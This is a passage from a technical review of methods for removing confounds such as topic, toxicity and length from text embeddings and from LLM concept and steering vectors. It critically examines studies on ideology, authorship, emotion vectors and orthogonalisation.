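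This distance might reflect only the loss of insults, which few people would object to. To check, the researchers removed toxicity from the embeddings and measured the distance again. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, rewrite tweets with toxicity scores above 0.5 in civil language, which lowered their average toxicity from 0.71 to 0.26. They computed ten main directions from the differences between the original and rewritten embeddings and projected these out of every tweet. They also tried regressing each embedding dimension on toxicity and keeping the residuals. One version used the score itself, and another used 1,000 indicators, one for each thousandth of the toxicity distribution, so that the relation could take any shape. The distance shrank somewhat after the projection but stayed substantial. The two regressions gave almost identical results, close to the original results.

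The regressions are weak evidence because their result was nearly guaranteed. Subtracting the average embedding at each toxicity level ensures that deleting the most toxic tweets no longer moves the overall mean, but the shift in the mean made up only about 4% of the original distance. The other 96% came from the change in spread, which the subtraction barely affects. Toxic tweets may add to the spread because they raise unusual subjects or because people insult one another in many different ways, and the residuals are compatible with both explanations.

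The projection is a better test because it removes all variation along ten dimensions. But these directions probably contain opinions as well as tone. In one rewritten tweet, a list of crimes attributed to the Prophet Muhammad became a statement that people have described him in various ways. The difference between the two embeddings therefore includes the accusation, which is part of what the study is meant to measure. Removing it would make the estimated effect of moderation too small.

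The researchers also replaced every toxic tweet in the collection with its civil rewriting, then deleted the rewritings of the same tweets. The resulting distance was almost the same as after the projection. Some agreement was expected, since both results depend on the same rewritings. Topic counts give more direct evidence that moderation removes content, because they need no projection. Apart from insults to politicians, moderation most affected tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter.

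### Filtering out the subject to find ideology

Chen, Walker and Saligrama (2023), in *Filtering Context Mitigates Scarcity and Selection Bias in Political Ideology Prediction*, treated the subject of a text as the confound and the author's ideology as the construct. They wanted to predict ideology when labels are few and come mostly from people with extreme views. They write a document's embedding as

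x = c(θ) + f(θ, z) + ε

Here θ describes which themes the document covers, such as guns or taxes, and z is the author's ideology. The vector c is a neutral context, f is the author's position on those themes, and ε is noise.

Many splits into c and f would fit the same embeddings, so Chen and colleagues add constraints. Each context vector must be a mixture of a few theme vectors, which confines all contexts to a low-dimensional space. A theme vector starts as the pooled embedding of neutral words, such as frequent words that the two sides use at similar rates. A neural network then adjusts the themes and positions together, so that the two parts add up to the embedding and the position predicts the available labels. For a new document, the model predicts from the position alone.

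When fewer than 20% of speeches from the US Congress had labels, this model predicted party more accurately than every competing method. Its lead grew as labels became scarcer, and it remained accurate when only 5% of speeches had labels, all from the most extreme speakers. In a separate test, crowd workers associated the context vectors with neutral words and phrases.

These checks support the filter as a way to predict party, but they don't show that the context contains no ideology. With few labels, a model can gain accuracy by discarding a weak signal along with a lot of noise. If Republicans and Democrats choose themes in different proportions, that difference is part of the context, which the filter treats as neutral. A researcher who counts the choice of subject as part of ideology would want to know how well the context vectors alone predict party.

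### Learning an ideological subspace from links between forums

Researchers without ideology labels can still use information about who talks to whom. In *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022) linked political Reddit forums from 2013 to 2019 that shared many users, assuming that linked forums tend to have similar ideologies. For each of 1,000 political concepts a year, such as "abortion", they averaged BERT's embeddings of the term within each forum. Comparing the same term across forums already keeps the subject roughly constant.

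Their model predicts the links from these embeddings while it shrinks them:

1. Multiply each embedding by a matrix R. A penalty on ‖RRᵀ − I‖² keeps R close to a pure rotation, which loses no information.
2. Predict which forums share a link from the rotated coordinates.
3. Penalise the length of each coordinate's weight vector, which sets the weights of unneeded coordinates to zero.

Hofmann and colleagues call the surviving coordinates the ideological subspace. It had between 6 and 19 of the 768 dimensions, depending on the year. On concepts and links held out from training, its average AUROC for predicting links was 0.692, compared with 0.698 for the full embeddings.

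This method keeps a small subspace and discards the rest, which may also contain ideology. Nearly equal scores show that the subspace predicts the links about as well as the full embeddings do, but they don't rule out that the discarded dimensions contain the same information. Predicting the links from the discarded dimensions would test this.

The subspace may also contain more than ideology. People visit two forums because both cover the same topic, such as Canadian politics or guns, or because they agree with both. Without ideology labels, the link scores cannot separate these reasons. Hofmann and colleagues instead examined the subspace's content and report that it encodes abstract evaluations and reflects changes in the left–right spectrum during Donald Trump's presidency.

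### Leaving the score alone and controlling for topic

If the analysis ends in a regression, researchers can leave the embeddings unchanged and add topic to the regression. Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) did this in *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough*, using 59,170 parliamentary speeches and 4.5 million politicians' tweets. They averaged the word embeddings of each text and computed its cosine similarity to a list of evidence words, such as "Studie" (study), and to a list of intuition words, such as "Bauchgefühl" (gut feeling). They then standardised both similarities and subtracted the intuition similarity from the evidence similarity. The average score fell from 0.205 in 2015–2019 to −0.147 in 2020–2025 for speeches, and from 0.027 to −0.035 for tweets.

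The fall could mean that politicians argue differently, or that they now discuss subjects that invite appeals to intuition. To separate the two, Saleth and colleagues clustered the texts into 29 topics and added an indicator for each topic to the regression (topic fixed effects). These indicators absorb each topic's average score, so the regression estimates the change over time only from texts on the same topic. The downward trend remained, as did the drop at the 2017 election, when the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) entered parliament.

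Fixed effects give a different answer from removing topic out of the text first. Suppose a parliament gives equally many speeches in an early and a late period, on two topics:

| Topic | Early score | Share of early speeches | Late score | Share of late speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0 | 80% | −0.4 | 20% |
| Immigration | −1 | 20% | −1.4 | 80% |

The overall average score falls by 1, from −0.2 to −1.2, although scores fall by only 0.4 within each topic. A regression with topic fixed effects recovers the 0.4. Subtracting each topic's average score before comparing the periods gives a fall of only 0.26. Most immigration speeches are late, so the immigration average contains much of the decline, and subtracting it removes part of the real change. The regression avoids this error because it adjusts the time variable for topic as well as the score. Residualising the embeddings by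 topic would shrink the trend in the same way for any score that is a weighted sum of their coordinates.

The clustering left 42.9% of the speeches and 50.8% of the sampled tweets without a topic, and Saleth and colleagues excluded these texts from the topic-controlled regressions. If the excluded texts follow a different trend, the estimates will not reflect it.

Fixed effects also don't remove topic from the score itself. The evidence list includes the German words for education, research and laboratory, so a speech about university funding may score high without citing any evidence. The fixed effects remove the average effect of each topic, but a shift from school funding to research funding within one topic could still change the score. In a check against human ratings, the score separated evidence-dominated from intuition-dominated passages moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.72. Individual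 raters hardly agreed with one another (a correlation of about 0.15), but averages over several raters were much more reliable.

The AfD may also have changed the debate partly by shifting its topics. Saleth and colleagues discuss the possibility that the party drew everyone towards immigration and identity, where intuition plays a larger role. Controlling for topic excludes this effect, which is right for a study of how politicians argue about a given subject but wrong for a study of how much intuition-based rhetoric voters hear. Saleth and colleagues report the estimates with and without topic side by side, so readers can use either. Reporting both does not help with clustering or document search, which need the vectors themselves to be changed.

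### Why topic predicts the author

Many people write repeatedly about the same few subjects, so a model trained to recognise authors will use a text's topic as a clue. These models are usually trained contrastively, with two texts by the same author as each matching pair, so any feature the two texts share helps the model match them, whether it is punctuation or a topic such as bicycles. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the resulting error with a model that attributes a text to Arthur Conan Doyle because it is detective fiction.

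Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, tested how much an authorship representation model depends on style. They trained it on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, and had it search for other texts by a query's author. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, the average across queries of one divided by the position of the first correct result.

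In one experiment, they replaced content words in the training texts with a blank marker and then tested the model on normal text. Masking all nouns made little difference. Masking all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which make up nearly half of the text, usually lowered the score slightly. For the model trained on fan fiction, masking only proper nouns raised the score on all three collections. Names of characters and places had evidently helped it identify stories, much as the Harry Potter characters formed a "topic" in Thompson and Mimno's work.

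They also paraphrased the queries, which changes the style but keeps most of the meaning. The table compares the authorship model with SBERT, a general-purpose model built to represent meaning.

| Collection | Authorship model, original | Authorship model, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
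| Amazon | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |

On Reddit and Amazon, the authorship model lost about 90% of its score, so it depended heavily on wording that paraphrasing changed. It kept over 40% on fan fiction, where the plot and characters survive a paraphrase. Paraphrases that lost the meaning could have produced the same drop. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding the least faithfully paraphrased half of each query, and they found almost no relation between a paraphrase's fidelity and the loss in rank.

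In another test, SBERT was better at sorting news articles by topic, while the authorship model was better at distinguishing styles such as Shakespeare, tweets and the Bible. Wang and colleagues conclude that the authorship embeddings mostly capture style but also contain a small amount of topic information.

### An orthogonalisation that removes no topic

Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, orthogonalise style embeddings to suit a simplified statistical model, not to project out topic. They describe each of 40,000 authors by a mixture of up to seven normal distributions in embedding space, on the theory that people have several styles. Fitting full covariance matrices for so many authors would be slow, so they assume that the coordinates are uncorrelated within each distribution. The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated, so they rotate the embeddings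 onto their principal components, which are uncorrelated over the whole collection. They keep every dimension, so the rotation removes no information. It improved the results for all six style embeddings they tried.

They also tested dropping some components. For 10% of the authors, keeping 50 to 60% of the components worked best and keeping all of them worked worst, probably because the components with the least variance add mostly noise. This deletion uses no topic labels, so the dropped components may not carry topic, and if topic causes much of the variation, the procedure keeps it.

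Their better evidence about topic comes from a test on held-out forums. For 2,669 Reddit users, they fitted each author's mixture on some forums and tested it on others. The true author was among the top eight candidates for 68.4% of texts, compared with 75.1% when they split each author's texts at random. Some of the accuracy came from features tied to particular forums, but most of it carried over to new ones. People often discuss related subjects in different forums, so the remaining accuracy may still partly reflect topic.

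Another of their arguments is much weaker. They reduced each style embedding to 96 dimensions and compared how the variance declines from the first dimension to the last. The embedding that worked best, SADIRI, had almost the same profile as StyleDistance, which was trained to ignore content. They infer that SADIRI's main directions are stylistic. But the profile shows only how much variance each dimension has, not what the dimension encodes, and any two steeply declining lists of values will be highly correlated.

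### Controlling content during training

A researcher could instead estimate topic directions in a finished authorship embedding and project them out. But He and colleagues proved that if two authors differ in how often they write about a topic, no edit can make the topic linearly unpredictable both overall and within each author's texts without also giving the two authors the same mean embedding. Training can avoid this problem if the paired texts by each author are always about different subjects, because the model then cannot match them by subject and has to use something else they share.

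*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares 40 models on 96 datasets, including style embeddings with different training methods. The table shows five of the models. The verification columns give the AUROC, times 100, for deciding whether the same author wrote two texts. Topic helps in the easy and medium sets but not in the hard one. Retrieval is the mean reciprocal rank, times 100, for finding an author's other texts. Content independence is the percentage of cases in which a model matches texts by style even though another text with the same content is available.

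| Model | How training controls content | Easy | Medium | Hard | Retrieval | Content independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | No control | 86.6 | 75.9 | 61.2 | 77.6 | 10.6 |
| STAR | No control | 88.4 | 76.0 | 58.3 | 67.0 | 14.1 |
| MSR | Masks content words | 88.9 | 73.4 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 12.4 |
| CISR | Pairs one author's texts on different topics | 79.4 | 70.7 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 32.3 |
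| StyleDistance | Uses synthetic pairs that separate style from topic | 75.5 | 69.2 | 62.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 |

Controlled pairs help when topic is uninformative, but the gain is small. CISR beats LUAR-CRUD by 4.4 points on the hard set, while LUAR-CRUD leads by 7.2 points on the easy set and by over 30 points on retrieval. Differences in the models' training data may explain some of the retrieval gap.

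Masking did little for content independence. MSR's score of 12.4 is close to those of the uncontrolled models, perhaps because masking only hides content words during training and does not teach the model to ignore them in normal text. MSR is also multilingual, unlike the other models, so this is not a clean test of masking. Even the best scores for content independence are low, since guessing would score 50 in the simplest version of the task, with one right answer and one distractor. StyleDistance's lead is inflated because its training data included two of the eleven datasets behind this score. Without them, it leads CISR by only about two points.

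Man and colleagues train one encoder for style and another for content. Their training pairs include texts by one author on different subjects and texts by different authors on similar subjects. A text generator must reconstruct each document from its style and content vectors. It must also predict whether two style vectors come from the same author and whether two content vectors come from texts on similar subjects, with a written explanation for each prediction.

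This stage of training raised the model's mean reciprocal rank from 94 to 97 on Amazon reviews and from 57.9 to 61 on PAN21, another authorship benchmark. LUAR, an older model without separate encoders, already scored 60.1 on PAN21. Better attribution doesn't prove that the style vector is free of content. The model assumes that the two vectors are independent given the document, but both could still encode its topic.

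### Whether style and content can be separated

Wang and colleagues describe the ideal embedding as one where style and content occupy perpendicular subspaces. The best reason to think this is possible is that people can express the same content in different ways. In the French experiment, a classifier trained only on short character sequences from the novels identified which of the three novelists was being imitated for 66% of the rewritings, where guessing would give 33%. Some features of each novelist's style had therefore carried over to stories with unrelated content.

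However, Wang and colleagues know of no way to remove all of a text's content while keeping its style, and they doubt that one exists. Their paraphrasing experiment shows a similar mixture of style and content. It was supposed to change only the wording, but SBERT, which should represent meaning, also got worse.

How well tone can be separated from content also depends on the topic. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, replacing toxic tweets with civil versions hardly changed the embeddings of tweets about education and voting. The embeddings changed most for tweets about racism and the police, where toxic language is common and often tied to what people are saying. A single toxicity direction estimated over all topics would therefore remove mostly tone from some discussions, but would also remove some of the argument from others.

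Whether topic counts as part of authorship is also a matter of definition, which experiments cannot settle. Wang and colleagues regard topic as a legitimate clue to authorship when a person writes about only a few things on a forum. An investigator trying to link two anonymous accounts has no reason to discard it, but a linguist studying whether a writer's syntax changed with age has reason to remove it, because a new interest could look like a new style.

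*STEB* reports two overall scores that reflect these different aims. One combines the tasks that researchers commonly use, many of which involve authorship. LUAR-CRUD leads on this score with 50.8, ahead of StyleDistance with 49.3. The other follows an explicit definition of style that requires a model to respond more to style than to content. On the second score, StyleDistance leads with 56.1 and LUAR-CRUD gets 43.6.

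Projection would not be safe on ordinary collections even if the subspaces were perpendicular, as the example of formality and conservatism in senators' speeches showed. Parallel texts, such as the French rewritings, hold content fixed, as do the translations that Lin and colleagues used. They are therefore a better source for estimating a style direction than the collection being studied, where authors choose both their subjects and their words.

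## Cleaning a concept direction instead of the documents

Researchers who study language models often project confounds out of a single direction that represents a concept, such as fear, rather than out of each text's vector. To find this direction, they average the model's activations (the numbers it computes at a given layer for each token) over texts that express the concept and subtract the average over other texts. The dot product of the direction with a new text's activations measures how strongly the text expresses the concept. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. If the fearful examples were longer than the others, the direction will also reflect length and give long texts higher fear scores.

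### The same projection on either side of the dot product

Let d be the concept direction, v a confound direction of length one, and h the activations of a text. Cleaning d gives d − v(v · d), and the score becomes

h · (d − v(v · d)) = h · d − (h · v)(v · d) = (h − v(v · h)) · d

The cleaned direction's score on the original text equals the original direction's score on the projected text, so for this score it makes no difference which of the two vectors the researcher projects.

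For example, suppose the first coordinate encodes length and the second fear, and the estimated direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). A long, mildly fearful text at (2, 1) scores 2.0, and a short, more fearful one at (−1, 1.5) scores 0.6. Removing length from d leaves (0, 0.8), and the scores become 0.8 and 1.2. Setting the first coordinate of both texts to zero and keeping the original d gives the same two scores.

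The equality does not extend to cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the text's vector. A text at (0, 1) gets the same cleaned score as the one at (2, 1), but their cosines with the cleaned direction are 1 and 0.45. The confound still affects the cosine after it is removed from the direction, because it adds to the length of the text's vector.

When a researcher steers a model towards fear, adding the raw direction also pushes it towards longer text. Adding the direction with text length projected out leaves the activations' length coordinate unchanged. Projecting text length out of the activations would remove information that later layers may depend on.

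With LEACE, the two sides need different formulas because its projection is oblique. It moves texts along s, the difference between the group means, but to get the same scores from unchanged texts, up to a constant, the researcher has to subtract a multiple of the classifier weights w from the direction:

d − w (d · s) / (w · s)

The result is perpendicular to s, so two groups with equal scores on everything else no longer differ because of s.

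### Why neutral text supplies the confounds

Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned their 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an orthogonal projection. According to Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, they did so because features unrelated to emotion could influence scores along the raw vectors. They had no list of these features, so they projected the top principal components of emotionally neutral dialogues out of the vectors, using enough components to explain half of the variance.

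Cleaning the concept direction reduces the noise in a score when neutral texts vary a lot along the deleted directions. Suppose neutral texts have a variance of 10 along the length axis and 1 along the fear axis, and fearful texts differ from them on average by d = (0.6, 0.8). Along the raw direction d, fearful texts score 1 higher on average, and the scores of neutral texts have a variance of 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 1 = 4.24, so the difference is 0.49 standard deviations. Along the cleaned direction (0, 0.8), the difference and the variance are both 0.64, so the difference is 0.80 standard deviations. If neutral texts had a variance of 1 along both axes, cleaning would lower the difference from 1 standard deviation to 0.80.

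Sofroniew and colleagues checked their vectors by inspecting 300 of the stories used to compute them and listing the words that each vector makes the model more likely to produce. For the guilt vector, these included "guilt", "conscience" and "shame". The researchers also compared the main axes of variation among the vectors with human ratings of 45 emotion words. The first axis correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second at 0.66 with arousal (how activated it is). These results support the vectors as representations of emotion, but they don't show what the cleaning contributed.

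### With and without cleaning in other models

Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open-weights Google model not trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 stories, twelve for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and cleaned the results with 500 neutral dialogues.

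The cleaning removed 18% of the vectors' variance, more than chance would produce. The 500 dialogues have at most 499 principal components, and the strongest 250 must explain at least half of the variance, so the step deleted at most 250 of 4,608 dimensions. Randomly oriented vectors would lose at most about 5% of their variance that way. But the size of the loss alone doesn't show whether the deleted part was a confound or emotion. The neutral dialogues started from the same 100 topics as the stories, including an eviction notice and an unexpected gift, so they may still vary in how pleasant their subjects are, even with carefully neutral wording.

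The table shows how the first two principal components of the emotion vectors correlate with human ratings of valence and arousal, respectively. The last two rows come from a baseline that averages Gemma's token embeddings for the stories before any layer processes them.

| Source of the vectors | Rating | Raw | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31 of 46 | Valence | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Layer 31 of 46 | Arousal | 0.619 | 0.668 |
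| Token embeddings | Valence | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| Token embeddings | Arousal | 0.282 | 0.179 |

At layer 31, cleaning slightly raised the correlations for both valence and arousal. With only 45 emotions, the uncertainty is much larger than the gain, and the 95% interval for the cleaned valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85. In the token embeddings, cleaning raised the valence correlation and lowered the arousal correlation. Arousal may still be present there, because cleaning changes the principal components of the vectors and may have moved arousal from the second component to another.

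The choice of emotions mattered more than the cleaning. When Hollowell used random subsets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median correlation with arousal fell to 0.43.

The small effect makes sense given how Hollowell built the collection. Every emotion has the same number of stories on every topic, so subtracting the overall average already cancels topic. The neutral dialogues also consist of questions to an AI assistant, some about code or arithmetic, and the main ways they differ from one another may have little to do with the confounds in short fiction.

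Cleaning a concept direction cannot repair a poor set of examples. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, write stories, tested both models on each set, and projected out the components of 40 neutral stories. In both models, arousal correlated with the second component at no more than 0.21 on Apertus's stories but at up to 0.45 on Gemma's. The difference therefore came from the stories, and the cleaning did not remove it.

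Other applications provide less evidence about the effect of cleaning. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal behaviour, cleaned its vectors with 250 neutral stories. The correct emotion then ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th by chance. This result doesn't show whether cleaning helped, because the raw vectors may have done just as well.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) compared raw and cleaned vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. Their neutral and emotional examples came from the same labelled dataset, so they were similar in genre. Cleaning made the vectors better at recognising emotions and aligned them more closely with a direction for positive versus negative sentiment. But they had chosen the layer by how well the cleaned vectors recognised emotions, which favours the cleaned vectors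 on that test. Cleaning did not consistently help a classifier that predicted sentiment from the eight emotion scores. A fitted classifier can partly cancel a shared confound by weighting the scores against one another, so projecting the confound out first is less necessary.

### A planted topic

Cleaning should matter more when the examples are unbalanced. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* with ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. Its score, from 0 to 2, combines how clearly the concept appears in the model's answer, how well the answer fits the instruction, and how fluent it is. For each comparison they built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from one of five topic clusters. They computed each concept's direction as the mean of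 its examples minus the average of all the concepts' means.

| Direction | AxBench score | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred, natural topics | 0.565 | – |
| Mean-centred, skewed topics | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Skewed topics, known topic direction removed | 0.583 | 0 |
| Skewed topics, label-free method | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew cut the score by 46%. The direction's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so topic accounted for 0.849² = 72% of its squared length. Since steering rescales the direction to length one, the part of the push that was not along the topic had only 53% of the full length. Projecting out the known topic direction restored the score fully. The score was slightly higher than with natural topics, though ten concepts are too few to read much into that.

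The label-free method, contrastive covariance steering, needs examples of several concepts but no topic labels:

1. For each concept, measure the scatter of its examples around the common centre in every direction. Scatter is the variance within the concept plus the squared distance of its mean from the centre.
2. Subtract the other concepts' average scatter, multiplied by a weight r, from the target's scatter.
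3. Keep the k directions in which the difference is largest, and project the target's direction onto them.

Suppose the target's mean is 2 from the centre along the topic axis and 1 along the concept axis, with a variance of 1 along each. Its scatter, the squared mean plus the variance, is then 5 along the topic axis and 2 along the concept axis. The other concepts cover many topics, so their average scatter might be 6 along the topic axis and 1 along the concept axis. With r = 1, subtracting their scatter from the target's gives −1 for topic and 1 for concept. Keeping only the concept axis, where the difference is positive, turns the direction (2, 1), which was mostly topic, into (0, 1).

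The method also improved steering when no skew was planted. On three models, the projection raised the AxBench score of mean-centred directions by 0.17 to 0.19. But Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r for each concept, and the scores were 0.14 to 0.19 lower when all concepts shared one setting. Most of the gain over plain mean-centring therefore seems to depend on tuning for each concept.

A natural topic, unlike a planted one, may be part of the concept. AxBench includes concepts such as words related to fishing, and removing a fishing topic from that direction would remove most of what it should express. The label-free method has a related risk, because it penalises any direction in which other concepts vary, including what they share with the target. When Xenos and colleagues tuned it for seven emotions on Llama 3.1 8B, steering for anger, contempt and sadness worked best with the penalty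 weight r set to zero.

### Random directions as a control

Deleting a direction always changes something, so researchers compare the result with that of deleting a random direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) makes this comparison for 17 concepts in 29 models. Deleting the concept direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction.

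Most of the nearly thousand-to-one ratio follows from geometry. Henry notes that the random result is about 1/d, the level expected by chance in d dimensions. The ratio therefore grows with the width of the model, regardless of how well the concept direction captures the concept. The concept direction was also the difference between the two groups' means, estimated at the same layer or the one before, so deleting it was bound to remove much of the separation.

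As a stricter control, Khan and colleagues compared deleting the subspace of the eight emotion vectors, which has seven dimensions because the vectors sum to zero, with deleting 50 random seven-dimensional subspaces. Activations are usually concentrated in certain directions, so deleting the emotion subspace could do more damage just because it changes the activations more. To rule this out, they deleted only a fraction β of the emotion component, chosen for each text so that both deletions changed the activations by the same amount. For example, if the random subspace held 0.7% of the squared length of a text's activations and the emotion subspace held 10%, β would be √(0.007/0.10) = 0.26.

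After this matching, deleting the raw emotion subspace lowered accuracy on tweet sentiment by 2.39 percentage points more than the random deletion did in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Khan and colleagues point out that even a matched control cannot prove that the effect is specific to emotion, since the deleted subspace may overlap with general sentiment.

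In their steering test, the raw and cleaned vectors differed more clearly. They built a valence direction by subtracting the average of the four negative emotions from the average of the four positive ones, and compared it with 50 random directions of equal length. The cleaned version shifted the model's sentiment judgement more than any of the random directions did, but the raw version shifted it less than the most effective one.

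Hollowell used random directions to examine what cleaned vectors respond to in ordinary text. For about half of the emotions, the highest-scoring token across 47,274 documents was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word. This looks like a leftover confound, but part of it is probably generic, because 200 random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, 66.0% of the time. The emotion vectors do find emotional passages, but a single high-scoring token is poor evidence of where the emotion is.

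### Making concept vectors orthogonal to one another

Some researchers treat related concepts as confounds for one another. From each concept's vector, they subtract its projection onto the space spanned by the other concepts' vectors, and keep the remainder as that concept's unique part.

To see what this removes, suppose joy and love share a strong component of pleasantness. On three axes (pleasantness, what is particular to joy, and what is particular to love), let

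joy = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and love = (0.8, 0, 0.6)

Both have length one, and their cosine is 0.64. Projecting love out of joy gives joy − 0.64 × love = (0.288, 0.6, −0.384), and projecting joy out of love gives (0.288, −0.384, 0.6). The table shows the scores of four texts.

| Text | Joy, raw | Love, raw | Joy, unique part | Love, unique part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful, at the joy vector | 1 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0 |
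| Loving, at the love vector | 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Both, at the sum of the two | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Merely pleasant, at (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The unique parts work well for telling the two emotions apart. The joyful text no longer scores on love, and if a text's activations are a sum of concept vectors, each unique part recovers how much of its own concept went into the sum.

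But the unique parts are poor measures of joy and love in the ordinary sense, because both emotions are pleasant and the projection deletes most of that. The loss grows with the number of related concepts. If joy shares its pleasantness with six other emotions built in the same way, its component on the pleasantness axis falls from 0.8 to 0.07. The projection also changes the cosine between joy and love from 0.64 to −0.64, so someone who compared the cleaned vectors would conclude that joy and love are near opposites.

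The projection leaves very little when two concepts are almost synonyms. In Hollowell's data, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987, so removing "scared" from "afraid" would delete 97% of its squared length. The remaining 3% would mostly reflect small, incidental differences between the two sets of stories, and rescaling it to length one would magnify them about sixfold.

The unique part of a concept vector depends on which other concepts the researcher includes, and adding a synonym can make a previously informative vector uninformative.

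Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used mutual orthogonalisation to study jealousy in eight models. They estimated one vector for another person's superiority and one for how much the area of comparison matters to one's self-image (relevance), both of which psychologists consider causes of jealousy. As a placebo, they estimated a third vector for whether a story takes place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Their paired stories differed only in the factor of interest, which already keeps many confounds out. Shou and Guan then made each vector orthogonal to the other two and regressed the model's jealousy score on the three resulting scores. Superiority and relevance received large weights, and the weekday a weight near zero.

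Orthogonalising before such a regression can mislead. The three cleaned vectors span the same space as the three raw ones, so the regression fits equally well and only the weights change. Suppose the jealousy score were identical to the raw superiority score, and the superiority and relevance vectors had a cosine of 0.5. A regression on the raw scores would correctly give weights of 1 and 0. A regression on the scores from the cleaned vectors, before any rescaling, would give 1.33 and 0.67, because it has to add the shared component back in. Relevance would appear to contribute although it played no part. The size of this error in the jealousy study depends on how much the raw vectors overlapped. A near-zero weight for the weekday doesn't rule out the error, which affects only factors whose raw vectors overlap with jealousy's.

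Orthogonal vectors are more useful for the study's steering experiments. Adding the unique part of superiority to the activations does not change the raw relevance score at that layer, so an immediate change in that score cannot explain the effect on the models' jealousy ratings. Steering along either psychological factor shifted those ratings in the expected direction, and steering along the weekday vector had little effect. The separation holds only at the layer where the researcher adds the vector, because later layers are nonlinear and can mix the factors again. Xenos and colleagues cite work showing that orthogonal vectors do not guarantee independent effects on a model's behaviour.
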